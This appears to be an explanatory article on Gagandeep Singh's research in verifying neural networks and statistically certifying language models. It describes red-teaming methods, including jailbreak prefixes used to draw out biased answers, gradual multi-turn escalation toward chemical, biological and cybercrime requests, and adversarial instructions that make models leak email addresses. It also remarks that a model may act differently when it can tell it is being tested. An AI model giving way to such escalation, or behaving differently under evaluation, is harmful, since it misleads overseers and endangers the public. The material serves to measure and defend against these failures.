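Proof reuse, the theme of Singh's CAREER award, saves a verifier from starting over whenever a developer compresses or retrains a network. The incremental verifier that Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues presented in 2023 records the case splits from the first proof and begins the new proof with the useful ones, since a slightly changed network usually needs similar splits.

A related technique shares work between questions about the same image. Suppose a verifier has shown that every set of neuron values inside a certain box at layer 2 leads to the correct label. It can store that box, called a template, and stop at layer 2 whenever a later question produces values that all lie inside it. In a seven-layer network where a layer-2 template covers 80% of the questions, the verifier skips five layers for those questions, which saves about 57% of the total work before counting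 the time to build and check templates.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* tests when proof sharing speeds up verification, using 750,000 questions per network. The existing strategy of always placing one template at layers 2 and 3 made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. Networks trained for certification usually benefited most.

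The difference depends largely on which ReLUs are undecided, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative. A template that covers many questions must include every undecided ReLU from all of them. If the undecided ReLUs differ greatly from one question to the next, the template becomes too coarse to prove anything. The paper's tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample questions and uses templates only where they are likely to save time. It was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed strategy, and on unsuitable networks it mainly helped by avoiding most of the slowdown.

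The 2025 survey that Singh co-wrote covers incremental analysis, the design of abstract domains, and the refinement of imprecise results. It also covers the use of verifiers during training, which matters because the easiest networks to verify are usually those trained to be verifiable.

### Whether the verifier itself is right

DeepPoly's rules are sound for exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so a tiny rounding error could make a false property appear proved. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues replaced each coefficient with a small interval and rounded lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Several competing verifiers of the time did not guard against rounding errors.

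Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not count that answer against a tool that had proved the property. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

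The rules themselves may also be wrong. When DeepPoly uses λ = 1, it has to store l as the neuron's smallest value. ReLU never gives a negative output, but if DeepPoly stored 0, the linear lower bound would allow values outside the interval, and other rules assume that this cannot happen. Singh and colleagues proved every rule by hand. With ConstraintFlow, a researcher only has to specify what the verifier stores for each neuron and how each operation updates it, and the automatic checker in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) does the proofs.

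A tool based on sound rules can still have bugs in its code. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from another established tool, nnenum, as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. They hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### What a robustness proof says about safety

Even a correct proof covers only its specification. For example, a network that gives the same wrong answer to every image counts as perfectly robust. A proof about one photograph doesn't apply to another, and small independent changes to pixels are a poor model of fog, dirt or an unfamiliar object. More realistic specifications can be extremely narrow. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

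Making networks certifiably robust also still lowers their accuracy. For that competition, Kaulen trained classifiers with recent methods for this. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one of them labelled 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and robust on 35%. With ε = 2/255, the figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of these images correctly.

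These objections apply mainly to image robustness, since DeepPoly and its relatives can check any property expressed as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Their results are more informative about safety when the inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu, a long-standing test case, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can specify which advice is acceptable across a range of encounters, and a verifier can check every situation in that range. Another benchmark set in the competition covers the entire bounded state space of simple control systems, but these have only two to six state variables. Nobody has a comparable way to specify which combinations of pixels in a camera image show a pedestrian.

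## Certifying language models, and his case for formal methods

Most work with DeepPoly is based on small changes to an input, which is a poor fit for text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. Bounds computed through a network as large as a language model also become too loose to prove anything, and companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights secret. In *Lumos*, a 2025 paper from Singh's group, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues call verification from a network's internals "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language-model systems.

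The group also no longer tries to rule out every failure, because some of the many possible prompts will always produce a bad answer. It instead uses statistical certification, which bounds, with a stated confidence, how often a model misbehaves on inputs drawn at random from a defined distribution. This only requires sending prompts to the model and reading its answers.

### From samples to a certificate

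The developer defines a distribution of prompts, for example a template and rules for filling it in at random. A program draws n prompts independently and sends them to the model. A judge, which may be a text search, a trained classifier or another language model, marks each answer as acceptable or not. If k answers fail, the 1934 Clopper-Pearson method uses k and n to compute a confidence interval for the true failure rate p.

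At 95% confidence, the upper end of the interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. If nothing failed, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

This gives 7.1% with 50 samples and 0.37% with 1,000. The formula does not include the number of possible prompts, so the method works for models of any size.

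Lowering the upper bound on a model's failure rate to one in a million takes about 3.7 million samples without a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a paper from outside Singh's group, reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a second distribution that yields harmful answers more often. It then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Its experiments cover only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

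Unlike a sound proof, the interval can miss the true rate up to 5% of the time. It is also affected by the judge's mistakes. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, and the judge catches every failure but also marks 5% of the good answers as failures, the measured rate will settle near 6%, and more samples will only narrow the interval around that wrong rate.

A certificate also does not limit the worst case. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a dangerous answer, a sample of 1,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker who knows that prompt can use it every time.

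### Certifying bias

The group applied the method to reading comprehension in early 2024 and to social bias that May. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from prompts that differ only in a demographic word, such as requests to complete a sentence about a male or a female engineer. It excludes questions whose answers should depend on the demographic difference. The program adds the same random prefix to each prompt, and a detector compares the model's answers. The set of prompts passes only if the detector finds no bias.

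The researchers used three kinds of prefix. The first was a string of random tokens (words or parts of words). The second mixed instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. The third slightly altered the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model, which is possible only for models with public weights.

Both kinds of jailbreak prefix were easy to generate, and they readily drew biased answers from leading models. Larger models were not consistently fairer, and the researchers suggest that the quality of safety training may matter more than size. They say their specifications cover average behaviour, because a random prefix is not necessarily the most damaging one.

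### Certifying conversations

An attacker can also approach a dangerous subject gradually. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 28 chemical and biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios, each based on one harmful request. For each scenario, they used language models to generate milder questions about related people or books, and kept 100 of these questions. They linked questions that were close in meaning but not nearly identical. A random path along these links gives a fairly natural conversation.

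They defined four distributions of conversations. In one, the program picks questions at random, ignoring the links, and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Two others follow the links, and one of these must end on a question close to the harmful request. In the last, the program moves away from the harmful request when the model refuses and towards it when the model answers. They sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and distribution and used GPT-4o as the judge.

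The table shows the failure rate for two of the distributions. Each entry is the median 95% interval across the scenarios.

| Model | Chemical and biological, linked questions ending near the request | Cybercrime, linked questions ending near the request | Cybercrime, random questions with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 2.8–20.5% |
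| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5–24.3% | 30.9–59.7% | 8.6–31.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct | 19.5–45.7% | 43.2–71.8% | 37.4–66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9–50.8% | 54.3–81.3% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Mistral-Large-2407 | 43.2–71.8% | 53.3–80.5% | 65.2–89.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's highest interval corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations. Nova Premier's lowest interval corresponds to no failures, the best result possible with 50 samples.

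The measured risk depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Jailbreaks worked well on DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly withstood them but did much worse on linked questions about cybercrime, so a developer who had certified it only against jailbreaks would have badly underestimated its risk. Models also often refused a question on its own but answered it in the middle of a conversation.

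Wang and colleagues compared their certified lower bounds with the failure rates on fixed tests. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower bound was more than five percentage points above the rate for single questions in 157 of 160 specifications. It exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22. Much of the difference therefore came from testing conversations instead of single questions, which an ordinary benchmark can also do. The comparison puts certification at a disadvantage, since a lower bound based on 50 samples lies well below the observed rate.

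Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, funded the study and has employed at least two of its authors. The researchers attribute Nova Premier's good results largely to built-in guardrails that block suspect content. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and a certificate for one model does not apply to its successor.

It also does not carry over to longer conversations. If a model is safe with probability 99% at each turn, the simplest calculation gives a lower bound of only about 37% on the probability that it stays safe for 100 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), also from outside the group, seeks tighter bounds by dividing conversations into regions of similar meaning and certifying behaviour within and between them.

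### Lumos and the driving tests

Each of the early studies needed its own code. In Lumos, a researcher writes the specification as a short program that describes the scenarios, how to sample them, how to turn them into prompts and what counts as success. The language handles the independent sampling and the statistics. Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote the bias and conversation specifications in Lumos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for every specification they evaluated, after they refined some of their descriptions up to three times.

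They then wrote new specifications for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A driving simulator rendered 200 random scenes for each specification, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about each scene. The table gives the certified share of correct answers.

| Question | Weather | Llava-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | clear | 89–96% | 78–88% |
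| Is a right turn possible? | hard rain | 50–62% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | clear | 19–30% | 49–61% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | hard rain | 58–71% | 79–90% |

The road is clear in every right-turn scene, so the correct answer is always yes, and a model that always answered yes would score 100%. Qwen2-VL's errors therefore consist of advising against a safe turn, in one example because "the visibility is poor", although the abstract presents its result in the rain as a critical safety failure.

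The braking results are more worrying. In clear weather Llava did worse than random guessing, and in one scene its answer was that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of the car.

### Constraining the output, and Beaver

The group also works on constraining a language model's output as it is generated. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and chooses one. SynCode, a framework that Singh announced in March 2024, removes every token that could not lead to text permitted by a given grammar, such as that of a programming language. A completed answer therefore always has valid syntax, although a valid program can still be wrong or insecure. Strict grammars can also make a model reason worse, because they leave no room for intermediate steps. CRANE, a later method, lets the model reason freely and enforces the grammar only on the parts that need it,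 such as a final formula.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unconstrained and calculates how likely it is to break a rule on a given prompt, without random sampling. The method applies only to rules whose violation later text cannot undo, such as a ban on revealing private email addresses.

Beaver searches the tree of possible answers and adds up their probabilities. Suppose it has found acceptable complete answers with a total probability of 0.6, and partial answers that already break the rule with a total of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is unexplored, so the model obeys the rule with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. More searching narrows the range, and *Beaver* proves that the bounds are sound at every step.

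Lumos can combine these bounds with random sampling of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether two small models would reveal addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection from the bankrupt energy company, when adversarial instructions came before the request. They wrote ten specifications and sampled 50 prompts for each. For Qwen-3 (4B), the average bounds on the probability of keeping the address private were 52% and 76%, so they report at least a 24% chance that the model reveals one. The bounds for Llama-3.2 (3B) were wider, from 39% to 90%.

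However, when the researchers sampled one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval for both models was 94–99%. The 24% figure covers everything the model could write, including answers that its default settings make less likely. A user with the default settings would probably see far fewer leaks.

### Singh's public argument

Singh's case begins with the weakness of existing tests. In 2024 he told Adams, for the university article *Keeping chatbots free of biases*, that safe answers on a small set of benchmark inputs do not guarantee good behaviour on unseen ones. The following year he and Deepika Chawla presented a position paper, *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, at a workshop on technical AI governance. The Lumos paper cites the position paper in support of certification, but also for the point that specifications are difficult to write.

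He made the case more fully in *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, his keynote at a PLDI workshop in June 2026. He argued that formal methods are "often dismissed as too rigid, complex, or unscalable" for the most advanced AI systems, but that his group's results show otherwise. Besides certification and constrained generation, he described training safer models and building agents that provably obey formal constraints, including some on privacy and misalignment. Proofs about misalignment would first require a precise definition of it.

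In *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI seminars, Singh claimed that his methods give stronger guarantees of generalisation than benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers search for failures. He concluded that formal verification needs "sustained, substantial investment".

The claim about generalisation holds in a limited sense. A certificate applies to unseen prompts from the same distribution, and freshly sampled prompts are less likely than a published benchmark to have appeared in a model's training data. But a benchmark randomly sampled from that distribution would support the same interval. Red teaming can find rare, serious failures that random sampling would miss, but it cannot show how common they are.

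Singh co-leads the university's policy working group with Jeremy Riel, an educational psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago. The group is part of the university system's Institute of Government and Public Affairs (IGPA) and includes specialists in law, public health, economics and education. According to IGPA's *Science And Technology* page, the group is prioritizing AI, particularly generative AI, to inform Illinois policy.

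### The dispute over formal methods

Much of the criticism of formal methods in AI safety responds to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model. The critics address this proposal or formal verification in general, not Singh's work.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that comparable proofs would be extremely valuable even without advanced AI, so their absence is evidence that they are impractical. For example, DNA synthesis machines don't come with a proof that nobody can use them to make smallpox, and drones don't come with a proof that they cannot crash. One commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because he had considered simulating entire human bodies to prove that a piece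 of DNA is safe, while the actual proposal was to check narrower questions about what a synthesis machine is making.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, another proponent accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence against them, but expected AI systems to become much more mathematically sophisticated. They have, which makes proofs easier to find but does not settle what to prove.

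Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, raised two further problems in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is the rounding error in floating-point arithmetic, which DeepPoly had to guard against. The other is that reality is partly unknown, which makes it hard to state the high-level properties people care about.

The floating-point objection hardly affects statistical certification, because the tests run the real system, including its rounding errors. Dickson's argument is also weaker here, since the group has already certified commercial models. But the group could do this only because a statistical certificate guarantees much less than the proofs Dickson had in mind. After 1,000 samples without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.37%, which would still allow 3,700 failures in a million conversations.

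The objection about an unknown reality applies in full to statistical certification. It doesn't need a complete model of the world, but someone still has to choose a distribution that resembles real use and a judge that recognises harm. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that designing a flawless judge for subjective properties is an open problem. A hundred questions about a cybercrime scenario cannot represent everything a determined criminal might ask, and a simulator may leave out whatever causes a crash on a real road. The model may also behave differently in use than it did under test, particularly if it can tell the two apart.
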